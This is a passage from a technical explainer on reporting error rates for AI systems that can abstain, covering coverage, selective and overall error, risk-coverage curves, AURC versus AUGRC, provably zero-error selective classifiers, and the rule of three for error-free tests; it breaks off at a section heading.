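# Reporting error-free performance when a system declines much of its input

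## How errors are counted when a system may decline to answer

Many AI systems can decline to answer some of the inputs they receive, which is called abstention. A language model can refuse a question, a screening program can mark a photograph as unreadable, and a driver-assistance system can hand the steering back to the driver. Abstention can make a system safer, since a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer, but it complicates any report of how often the system errs. A claim of "no errors" means zero errors out of some number of cases. That number may include every case the system received or only the cases it answered, and the two can differ by a factor of ten or more.

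For each input, the system answers correctly, answers wrongly, or declines. With language models, the line between answering and declining is unclear. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, but it also describes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. If the guess is wrong, one evaluator may record an error and another a refusal, so evaluators need to decide how to classify these responses before they start counting.

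### The four rates

Suppose a system receives N inputs. It gives an answer or acts on A of them, the accepted cases, and E of those answers are wrong. Three rates follow:

- Coverage = A / N
- Selective error = E / A
- Overall error = E / N = coverage × selective error

The research literature usually calls selective error "selective risk" and overall error "generalized risk". A further rate is necessary when abstention takes the form of deferral, meaning that a person or another system must decide the declined case. If those later decisions add D errors, then:

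- Whole-process error = (E + D) / N

Someone who already has an answer from the system needs the selective error, the chance that an accepted case is wrong. Someone about to submit a case needs the overall error, because they don't yet know whether the system will accept it. A hospital that has to treat all its patients needs the whole-process error. When E is zero, selective and overall error are both zero whatever the coverage, so neither measures how much the system declined, and D may still be large.

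A single test can yield very different error rates, all of them correct, depending on which cases are counted. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) built a program that suggests no biopsy, recommends a biopsy, or passes the image to a radiologist. On 5,000 images it passed on 31%, and it suggested no biopsy for 14 cancers. The study reports those 14 as 0.39%, which is their share of all 3,574 malignant images, including the 708 that went to a radiologist. Among the 443 images for which the program suggested no biopsy, the same 14 cancers make up 3.2%. That share would be lower in an ordinary clinic, because 71.5% of the images in this collection were malignant. Judging from the published counts, the program also recommended a biopsy for 148 benign images. Counting both kinds of mistake, its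 selective error was 162 out of the 3,443 images it classified, or 4.7%.

### How abstention hides difficulty

Suppose a system receives 1,000 inputs, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. It gets 1% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong, which makes 8 errors plus 80, an error rate of 8.8%. If the system declines the 200 hard inputs, its selective error drops to 1%, because the 80 errors on those inputs are no longer counted. The system itself has not improved, and it would still make the same 88 errors if it had to answer every input.

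| Policy | Coverage | Selective error | Overall error | Whole-process error, if the reviewer is as error-prone as the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Decline the 200 hard inputs | 80% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Decline 200 inputs at random (expected values) | 80% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 8.8% |

The last column does not change, so any real gain has to come from whoever decides the declined cases. If a reviewer errs on only 10% of the hard inputs, the system makes 8 errors and the reviewer makes 20, and the error rate of the whole process falls to 2.8%.

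Random refusal affects the two error rates differently. It lowers overall error from 8.8% to 7.0% merely because the system gives fewer answers, and refusing everything would lower it to zero. Selective error falls only if the system refuses a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Lowering it through refusal therefore requires some skill at telling hard inputs from easy ones, which is useful but different from being able to answer the hard ones.

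### When declining is worth its cost

Whether the 200 refusals were a good idea depends on how much harm a refusal does. The question goes back to early work on machines that read characters. In a 1957 paper, C. K. Chow designed one with an output channel for each character and another for rejection. The paper also presents "an error-free recognition system". Chow gave the general relation between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

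Chow's rule is to abstain when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for an abstention, the system should answer only if the chance that its best answer is wrong is no more than d. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule as a threshold on the probability of the most likely class, set by the relative penalties for error and rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case d = 0.2, in which the system answers whenever the probability of its most likely class exceeds 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

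The chance of a wrong answer on the hard inputs above is 0.4, so declining them lowers the error total as long as a refusal counts as less than 0.4 of an error. If a refusal counts as 0.1 of an error, the total is 88 for answering everything and 8 + 20 = 28 for declining the hard inputs. If a refusal counts as 0.5, declining them raises the total to 8 + 100 = 108, so the system that answers everything and makes 88 errors is better.

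Removing the last few errors takes many more refusals per error than removing the earlier ones. After the system has declined the hard inputs, 8 errors remain among 800 easy ones. If it is equally confident about all 800, it cannot pick out the 8 and can guarantee zero errors only by declining everything. Each refusal of a hard input removed 0.4 errors on average, whereas each further refusal removes 0.01. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which extends Chow's analysis to quantum measurement, finds the same pattern in general form, with rejection helping most at the start and less and less as the target error falls.

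Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. In real problems they usually are not, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out, citing work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were badly off. The rule also requires a penalty for refusing, and often nobody can say what it should be. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), by Franc, Prusa and Voracek, sets out two alternatives that don't need this penalty. One maximizes coverage while keeping selective error within a chosen limit, and the other minimizes selective error at a chosen coverage. With either, a developer can add a suitable uncertainty score to a finished classifier and adjust the threshold without retraining.

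### The risk-coverage curve

Most systems that abstain use a confidence score to rank answers from most to least likely to be right, and decline whenever the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots selective error at every coverage, and one can build it by hand for a small test.

Suppose a system has answered ten questions, and an evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, highest first. The answers ranked 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. The evaluator goes down the list, accepting one more answer at each step.

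| Answers accepted | Newest answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right each time | 10% to 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | wrong | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30.0% | 30% |

"Zero errors at 50% coverage" is a true description of this system, and it is one point on the curve. At 60% coverage one answer in six is wrong, and at full coverage three in ten. Anyone who has seen the table can also pick the 50% point because the sixth answer is wrong, which is why the threshold should be set on other data before the test begins. (Five right answers in a row would in any case be compatible with a high true error rate.)

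Selective error can fall as coverage rises. Here it is lower at 80% coverage than at 60%, because the two answers after the mistake at rank 6 are correct. Overall error can only stay level or rise as the system accepts more. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses a system that declines at random as its baseline. Random refusal gives a flat line at the full error rate, which is 30% here, and a useful confidence score lowers the curve below that line.

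### One number for the whole curve

Researchers who compare many methods want a single figure, and the most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. Lower is better. On a finite test, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it as the plain average of the selective errors at each step. For the ten answers:

AURC = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 10 ≈ 0.096

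Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this is the wrong quantity to average. Selective error is a conditional probability, the chance of a mistake given that the system has already accepted the case. That is a sensible thing to tell the person whose case it is. Averaging it over all thresholds, however, mixes steps with one accepted answer and steps with thousands, and gives them the same weight. They propose averaging the overall error instead, which yields the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. As a simple average over the ten steps:

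AUGRC = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.08

The AURC and the AUGRC differ in how much weight they give a confident mistake. With N answers, an error at rank t adds 1/N × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) to the AURC and (N − t + 1)/N² to the AUGRC. In the ten-answer test, the error at rank 6 adds 0.065 to the AURC and 0.05 to the AUGRC. At rank 1, it would have added 0.293 and 0.10, which is about 4.5 times as much to the AURC and twice as much to the AUGRC.

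Comparing the system above, system A, with two more imaginary systems shows the consequence. System B gets nine of its ten answers right, but its one mistake is the answer with the highest confidence. System C gets only five right, but it is more confident in all five than in any of its mistakes.

| System | Ranks of the errors | Right answers | Selective error at 50% coverage | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
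| A | 6, 9, 10 | 7 of 10 | 0% | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| B | 1 | 9 of 10 | 20% | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| C | 6 to 10 | 5 of 10 | 0% | 0.177 | 0.150 |

System B is much worse than system C by AURC but better by AUGRC. Traub and colleagues found a clearer case on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where one method had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better than another but received a worse AURC. A handful of confident errors, out of a total of 446, caused this, and the confident errors of both methods turned out to be on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Across six datasets and 13 ways of scoring confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

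Luo and colleagues, who train language models to optimize the AURC directly, consider its heavy weight on confident mistakes sensible rather than a flaw, because the most confident answers are the ones that survive a strict threshold. Both views seem defensible. A user who will accept only the most confident tenth of answers has good reason to avoid system B, while a researcher who wants to compare methods across all thresholds, and whose test labels contain some mistakes, has good reason to prefer the AUGRC.

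The method of calculation matters too, more than one might expect of a published figure. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range covered. Applied to system A, that procedure gives an AURC of 0.090 instead of 0.096. The same study warns that pooling predictions from several test rounds can yield an appreciably different value from averaging the rounds. For the AUGRC, Traub and colleagues also derive a formula from the accuracy (acc) and the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

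AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

System A ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 19 of its 21 right-wrong pairs, and the formula gives 0.065, compared with 0.08 from the simple average. These gaps almost disappear on a test of thousands of cases, but on a small test they can be larger than the difference between two systems.

Neither area shows how a system performs at the threshold actually in use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method that has a favourable area because it does best at coverages between 50% and 70%, although it is a poorer choice at 80%. Sadib and colleagues found a related problem with the thyroid images. Two alternative measures of uncertainty ranked the errors better than their chosen one by both AURC and AUGRC, but none of the three was best on every outcome that mattered for sorting patients. Some authors therefore report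 points on the curve beside the area. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, gives the selective error at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. For system A, these errors would be 0%, 14.3%, 12.5% and 22.2%, which are harder to headline than the single figure of 0.096 but considerably more informative.

### Comparing systems at matched coverage

When two systems decline different amounts, their error rates do not show which is better. Suppose a rival system answers all 1,000 inputs from the earlier example and gets 0.5% of the 800 easy ones and 20% of the 200 hard ones wrong. Its error rate is 4.4%, against 1% for the system that declined the hard inputs. But on the 800 inputs that both answered, the rival's error rate is only 0.5%, half that of the other system. A fair comparison uses matched coverage, where both systems answer the same share of the same inputs.

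*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two language models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over all questions, the first has the lower rate of wrong answers, 0.05% against 8%, but the second has the higher rate of right answers, 72% against 4.95%. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Any single score must count a refusal as a right answer, a wrong answer or something in between, so the score can change just because a model refuses more or less often.

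Their experiment compares two ways of making a model abstain. In selective answering, the model always produces an answer and a separate confidence score decides whether to release it. In abstention training, the model itself learns when to refuse. The trained model then has one fixed coverage, a single point in the plot, so the comparison moves the threshold of the selective method until its coverage is the same. To see where any advantage comes from, they split selective error at coverage c into parts:

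selective error = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate before abstention, G_ans is the net share of answered questions that training has corrected, and G_dis is the share of refused questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the example of easy and hard inputs, r₀ = 0.088, c = 0.8, training corrected no answers, and the original model would have got 80 of the 200 refused questions wrong. The formula gives 0.11 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.01, which matches the 1% found before, and all of the improvement came from choosing what to refuse.

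Zhang and colleagues tested three small open models on three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, a training method that by default rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for a refusal, had a mean selective error of 26.9%. Selective answering on the untrained models, using a confidence score based on how far repeated answers agree in meaning, had an error of 31.3% at the same coverage. The two methods were about equally good at choosing which questions to refuse. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions refused by TruthRL wrong, compared with 84.6% of those refused by selective answering. TruthRL's advantage came from giving more right answers. Two other training methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, did about 5 and 7 percentage points worse than selective answering on the untrained model at the same coverage.

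The researchers then trained the models for accuracy alone and afterwards added a separate confidence score, produced by a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. At matched coverage, this approach beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by a modest 1.5 points on average. The same method of comparison applies to larger systems and longer tasks, but the result may not, because the models tested had seven or eight billion parameters and answered short questions from memory.

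The study also excludes some questions from all its figures, keeping only those for which every compared method produced a valid output rather than a malformed or endlessly repeating response. It gives two fair reasons for this. An invalid answer has no meaningful confidence, and most of the failures came from the untrained models, so counting them as errors would have made the new method look better than it should. The exclusion seems right for comparing how well the methods abstain. But a person who received a malformed response still got no answer, and the published coverage leaves that case out.

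### A weak predictor or a weak confidence score

A risk-coverage curve can be poor because the system gives too many wrong answers, or because it gives good answers overall but ranks some wrong ones ahead of right ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, separate these causes by comparing each system with an ideal version that gives the same answers but ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If the accuracy at full coverage is a, the ideal version is always right up to coverage a, and beyond that its accuracy is a divided by the coverage. The distance between the real curve and the ideal one is the selective classification gap.

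With seven right answers, System A would ideally make no errors up to 70% coverage. Its error rate exceeds the ideal by 16.7 percentage points at 60% coverage and 14.3 points at 70%, and matches it at every other level. System C has no gap because its confidence score is perfect, but its predictor is poor, since half its answers are wrong. System B has an accurate predictor, but its confidence score fails where it should be most reliable. A report could claim zero errors at 50% coverage for both A and C, even though A has two more right answers above that point.

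Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by a sum of five terms: ambiguity in the inputs, the limits of the predictor, ranking errors, noise from a finite sample, and a remainder for imperfect training and changed conditions. Because this is an upper bound and the terms interact, it does not show exactly how much each contributes. A system is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rescaling confidence without reordering the answers does not change the curve, because the system still accepts the same cases at each coverage, though developers often calibrate a system in the hope that it will abstain better. On CIFAR-100, a photograph collection with 100 classes, the most widely used rescaling method improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the answers, reduced the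 gap the most. Luo and colleagues also distinguish calibration from ranking in language models. A system that is right seven times in ten and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot help it decide which answers to decline.

The two weaknesses turned up separately in a much older test. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed results from a conference at which more than 25 organisations had submitted programs for reading handwritten digits. The most accurate program at full coverage, with about 1.6% of digits wrong, gained the least from rejection, and its curve flattened almost immediately. Another program's rejections looked remarkably efficient because 90% of the digits it rejected had deliberately been given a wrong answer, a character that was not allowed.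 This raised the program's error rate at full coverage, so almost every rejection removed an error, but it did not improve performance after rejection. A small gap therefore cannot be judged without knowing the accuracy at full coverage.

The predictor and the score can also both fail when the inputs change. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as they corrupted test images more severely, and systems gave wrong answers with high confidence. When Sadib and colleagues applied the thyroid program unchanged to 614 images from a different collection, it mostly declined instead, and the share passed to a radiologist rose from 31% to 84%.

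## Classifiers proved never to err, and how much they refuse

A confidence score can be highest for a wrong answer, so declining the least confident answers cannot guarantee zero errors. For some classifiers, a theorem does guarantee zero errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how often the main method has to abstain and found a case in which it can never answer.

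### Answering only where all the rules agree

The method starts with a fixed set of candidate rules, each of which gives a yes or a no for every possible input. Training discards every rule that gets any training example wrong. If all the remaining rules give the same answer for a new input, the classifier returns that answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every candidate rule has a single cut-off, with "yes" at or above it and "no" below. In the training data, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.42 are noes, and 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90 are yeses. Any cut-off above 0.42 and up to 0.55 fits the data. All of these cut-offs make 0.30 a no and 0.60 a yes. But 0.50 is a yes if the cut-off is 0.45 and a no if it is 0.52, so the classifier abstains. It abstains only between 0.42 and 0.55, the closest no and yes in the training data, which is 13% of inputs if they are evenly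 spread.

Its answers cannot be wrong. The training labels came from the true rule, so training never discards that rule. Whenever all the remaining rules agree, the true rule is among them, so their shared answer is correct. This argument doesn't rely on probability, and it holds even for inputs that look nothing like the training examples or that an adversary has picked.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other method with the same guarantee can answer more often. Suppose another method answers "yes" at 0.50. The true cut-off might be 0.52, which fits the training data just as well, and then the answer would be wrong. So even if that method is usually right, it can't guarantee that it never errs.

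Rivest and Sloan (1988) had already used the same idea in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. They called a learning procedure reliable if the program it produces is never wrong when it answers yes or no, and noted that a program can achieve this by answering "I don't know" to everything. They therefore also required that, with high probability, the program rarely answers "I don't know". Their procedure learned a complicated concept, such as the tax authorities' definition of a dependent, one part at a time with a teacher's help. It kept a list of every formula that might describe each part and answered only when the formulas on each list agreed.

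### When the assumptions fail

The proof requires correct training labels and a true rule that is among the candidates. Sometimes a failure of one of these conditions can be detected from the data. For instance, if 0.70 were labelled "no", no cut-off would fit the six examples. But suppose the true cut-off is 0.30 and the mislabelled example is the one at 0.42. Cut-offs between 0.42 and 0.55 still fit all six examples, and they all give "no" at 0.35, so the classifier answers "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

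A missing rule can be just as hard to notice. Suppose the numbers are rescaled blood-sugar readings and "yes" means dangerous. Very low readings are dangerous as well as high ones, so no single cut-off can separate dangerous readings from safe ones. If the training data include no very low readings, every surviving cut-off classes a reading of 0.02 as safe.

El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that "perfect learning", their name for the zero-error case, makes little sense when labels are noisy. A weaker guarantee is still possible. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* presents a method whose answers match those of the best rule in the collection, so if that rule is wrong on 3% of the accepted cases, the classifier is too. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the approach as discarding rules that make more training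 errors than the best one and answering where the rest agree.

### How much the classifier answers

The coverage, unlike the correctness of the answers, depends on luck in the training data. Suppose there are F candidate rules and m training examples, drawn at random from the same source as the new inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (F × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

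With 100 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is 1 − (69.3 + 3.0)/1,000, or 92.8%. With 100 examples it drops to 27.7%, and with 72 or fewer the bound guarantees nothing. (If there are fewer possible inputs than rules, the number of inputs takes the place of F.)

The proof bounds the chance of low coverage by considering every group of rules that could survive training. A group whose rules all agree on at most a share 1 − ε of the inputs survives intact only if all m training examples fall where they agree. The chance of that is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most 2^F groups, so the chance that any such group survives is at most 2^F × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

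This bound contains the number of rules itself, whereas the standard bound for a classifier that answers everything, which El-Yaniv and Wiener quote for comparison, contains only the logarithm of that number. The table applies each bound to 1,000 training examples at 95% confidence.

| Candidate rules | Coverage guaranteed with zero errors | Highest error rate if the classifier answers everything |
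|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.8% | 0.76% |
| 500 | 65.0% | 0.92% |
| 1,000 | 30.4% | 0.99% |
| 2,000 | no guarantee | 1.06% |

Both columns show worst cases, and a real classifier may do much better. But El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a collection of rules for which refusals do reach this level, up to a constant factor, so the steep fall in coverage is not just a weakness of the proof. Each rule in the collection labels one input "yes" and all others "no", so a training example labelled "no" eliminates at most one rule.

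### When certainty means refusing everything

With infinitely many rules, the formula no longer helps, and how often the classifier abstains depends on the shape of the rules. The cut-off on a line is a favourable case. After n random examples, a new input can fall in the gap only if it is the closest of all n + 1 points to the cut-off on its side, so the chance is at most 2/(n + 1). If the classifier is given the right answer after every case, it will abstain on average at most about 14 times in the first 1,000.

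*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) puts total refusals for T cases at no more than 2 log T, even when an adversary inserts extra inputs among the random ones. That total excludes refusals on the inserted inputs, and an adversary who keeps choosing points inside the gap can make the classifier decline all of them.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's unfavourable case uses points in a plane. The candidate rules are all the straight lines, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(", with yeses on the right-hand arc and noes on the left. A new point on the right-hand arc sticks out slightly beyond the straight segment between its neighbours in the training data. A line can pass just behind it, putting it on the "no" side while keeping every training example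 on its correct side. A line midway between the arcs also fits the training data but puts the new point on the "yes" side. Because the two lines disagree, the classifier has to abstain. This happens at every new point, however many examples the classifier has seen, so its coverage is zero.

Yet this problem is easy for a classifier that is allowed to err. After training on 10,000 examples, the zero-error classifier gives no answers, while any line that fits those examples has an error rate below 0.7% with 95% confidence, by another standard bound that the paper quotes.

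Other arrangements of the inputs allow much higher coverage. If the inputs come from a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the share refused shrinks at least as fast as (log m)^(d²)/m, up to a constant, where m is the number of training examples and d is the number of measurements per input. With two measurements, the exponent is 4 and the bound soon becomes useful as m grows. With ten, the exponent is 100 and, ignoring constants, the bound guarantees no coverage until m reaches around 10^280, though actual coverage could be far higher. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) tightens the general coverage bounds, typically by at least a logarithmic factor.

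### What a few mistakes buy

Much of this refusal comes from insisting on exactly zero errors. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, reviews an example in which exactly one binary string of a given length is labeled "yes" and the rest are labeled "no". There are 1,048,576 binary strings of 20 digits, and a classifier that must never err may have to abstain on 1,048,575 of them before it can be sure which one is the "yes". A classifier that instead answers "no" until someone corrects it makes only one mistake.

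The survey also describes a general algorithm for a finite collection of F rules. It makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1) × F^(1/(k+1)) times. For a million rules, the zero-error method can need 999,999 abstentions. Allowing one mistake reduces the limit to 2,000, and allowing two reduces it to 300.

Goel and colleagues give a similar example on the line, where the inputs labelled yes fill two separate intervals and inputs from one of them are very rare. A classifier that must be certain declines every new input, since any of them might lie in the rare interval or in a gap between the two. If the classifier instead answers whenever the nearest examples on both sides have the same label, it makes at most four mistakes, however long the sequence, and its refusals on random inputs grow only with the logarithm of the number of cases. For most purposes that seems much better,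 though nobody could then call the classifier error-free.

### Unanimous answers to questions about geography

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied the idea to semantic parsing, the task of turning a question into a formal query that a computer can execute. "Area of Ohio", for example, becomes area(OH). Each candidate rule is a mapping that assigns every word a fixed set of query symbols, and the output for a question is the sum of what its words contribute. The training examples pair whole questions with whole queries and do not show which word produced which symbol.

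Suppose the training questions are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Four mappings fit, because the symbol for a city could come from "cities" or "in", and the symbol for area from "area" or "of". All four give the same output for "area of Ohio", so the system can answer that question even though it was not in the training data. The answer is the output for "cities in Ohio", minus the output for "cities in Iowa", plus the output for "area of Iowa". The four mappings disagree on "area in Ohio", so the system outputs "don't know".

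Realistic problems have far too many mappings to compare one by one. El-Yaniv and Wiener had faced the same difficulty with straight lines. They added the new input to the training data, first labelled yes and then labelled no, and abstained if they could find a line to fit each version. Khani and colleagues found a check that needs less computation. They let the mappings contain fractions, so that the mappings that fit the data form a continuous region. The program picks one mapping inside this region and a second at random from a small ball around it. If the two give the same output for a question, then, with probability 1, every mapping in the region does. This works because, when mappings disagree about a question, those that give the same output as the first form a thin slice of the region, and a random draw has zero probability of landing on it. Allowing fractions adds mappings that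 have to agree, which can cause extra refusals but not errors.

The method achieved 100% precision on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. This means that every answer it gave was right. It recovered the correct symbols for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%. Since no answer was wrong, 59% is also its coverage for complete queries, about 165 of the 280 questions.

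The theorem does not explain that result, because real English broke its assumptions. "Largest" means longest in "largest river" but biggest in "largest city", so a word does not always contribute the same symbols. The researchers therefore used pairs of neighbouring words as the units. They also merged two symbols, allowed words to contribute negative amounts, and removed every training example that their best-fitting mapping could not reproduce exactly. They say that their modelling assumptions are incorrect for real data. The 100% is therefore an ordinary test result, based on about 165 answers. On artificial data generated to satisfy the assumptions, precision was 100%, as the theorem requires, even after the researchers corrupted up to a known number of the training symbols. Coverage fell as that number rose.

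The best conventional parser of the time had 91.1% precision and recall. At that rate it would get about 255 of the 280 questions right and 25 wrong, whereas the unanimous system got 165 right and declined 115. Weighing refusals against errors, as Chow's rule does, makes the unanimous system preferable only if a refusal counts as less than about 0.22 of an error. Khani and colleagues caution that the systems are not quite comparable, because the conventional ones relied on more hand-designed features. They suggest using the unanimous system for the questions it can answer and a conventional parser or a person for the rest.

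### Agreement among trained models is weaker

These proofs require agreement among all the rules that fit the data. Agreement among a few trained models doesn't give the same guarantee, because they may share a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. A system that answered only when these two models agreed would have given a wrong answer to roughly one in five test questions.

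Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) applies the stricter kind of unanimity to image classifiers. A trained network first turns each picture into a point in space. The candidate rules are all the ways of labelling these points that fit a few labelled pictures and whose preference for one label over another changes no faster than a set limit. Every such rule must assign the label "cat" to points close enough to a picture labelled "cat". The classifier answers only where all the candidate rules give the same label.

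The proof shows that the rules agree. Khosravani states that this agreement implies a correct answer only under further assumptions, such as the classes occupying separate regions of the space. The highest coverage in the tests ranged from 14% to 85%. With 50 of 10,000 photographs labeled, coverage was 80% when those 50 were chosen one way and 14% when they were chosen another way.

### What a statement of the guarantee must include

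For the example with 100 rules, an honest statement would read: "If one of these 100 rules is exactly right and the training labels contain no mistakes, the classifier never gives a wrong answer. With 95% confidence, it answers at least 92.8% of inputs from the same source as its training examples." It specifies the source because inputs from elsewhere may all fall where the rules disagree. The classifier would then refuse every one, and the promise of no wrong answers would still be true.

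The GeoQuery result needs a different statement, because its assumptions were known to be false. A suitable one would be that the system answered about 165 of 280 questions and made no errors on them, after the researchers had removed training examples that did not fit the model. Calling that result "guaranteed" would be a mistake, even though the theorem behind the method is correct.

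## What a test with no errors proves

Khani and colleagues' system answered about 165 geography questions without a mistake, but a system that errs on average once in every 200 answers would do the same about 44% of the time. A test with no errors is therefore compatible with a range of error rates, and the top of that range falls as the system answers more questions.

### The rule of three

Suppose the true selective error is p and the accepted cases are independent of one another. One answer is right with probability 1 − p, so n answers are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

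(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 165 answers with no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 1.8%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 tests of this length would be free of errors.

Statisticians call 3/n the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. They worked out the limit for individual published series of appendix and gall-bladder operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a damaged blood vessel. One series could not rule out 12 such outcomes per 100 operations, and the most reassuring could not rule out 4 per 1,000.

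When a system may decline inputs, n is the number of inputs it accepts. The table shows what a test of 1,000 inputs with no wrong answers proves at three levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Accepted cases | 95% limit on selective error | 95% limit on overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 600 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The limit on overall error, shown in the last column, is always 0.3%, and it would be the same for a system that declined all 1,000 inputs. At 10% coverage, a developer who quotes this limit can therefore advertise a figure ten times lower than the limit on selective error.

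Showing that an error rate is very low takes many test cases, even if the system makes no errors. In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, a study of false alerts about human-written text, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) say that showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 accepted cases with no errors. If the system accepts only 10% of its inputs, the tester has to collect about 30,000 inputs but check only the accepted ones. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,740 accepted cases. Mandap and colleagues also require the tester to fix the procedure and the number of cases in advance, since a tester who starts again after every error will eventually get a run with none.

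When many developers each run one test, some may get an error-free result by luck. Among 20 systems with a true error rate of 3%, about one will get through 100 cases without an error, and its developer is the most likely to advertise the result.

The limit is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of them look more frequent than they are. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, the limit is 1 in 100, even if the true rate is one in a million. The rule also applies to subgroups, where the limit is often much higher because they contain fewer answers. If 30 of 600 error-free answers concern children, the limit for children is 9.5%.

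Some other common methods fail when there are no errors. A bootstrap, for example, estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results. If every observed answer is right, every draw is right too, and the interval for the error rate runs from zero to zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out the same problem in comparisons of language models where no disagreement turns up. That paper uses a two-sided interval, whose upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 100 clean cases this gives 3.6%, compared with 3.0% for a one-sided bound. Either version is fine as long as the report names it.

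### One error in 52 answers

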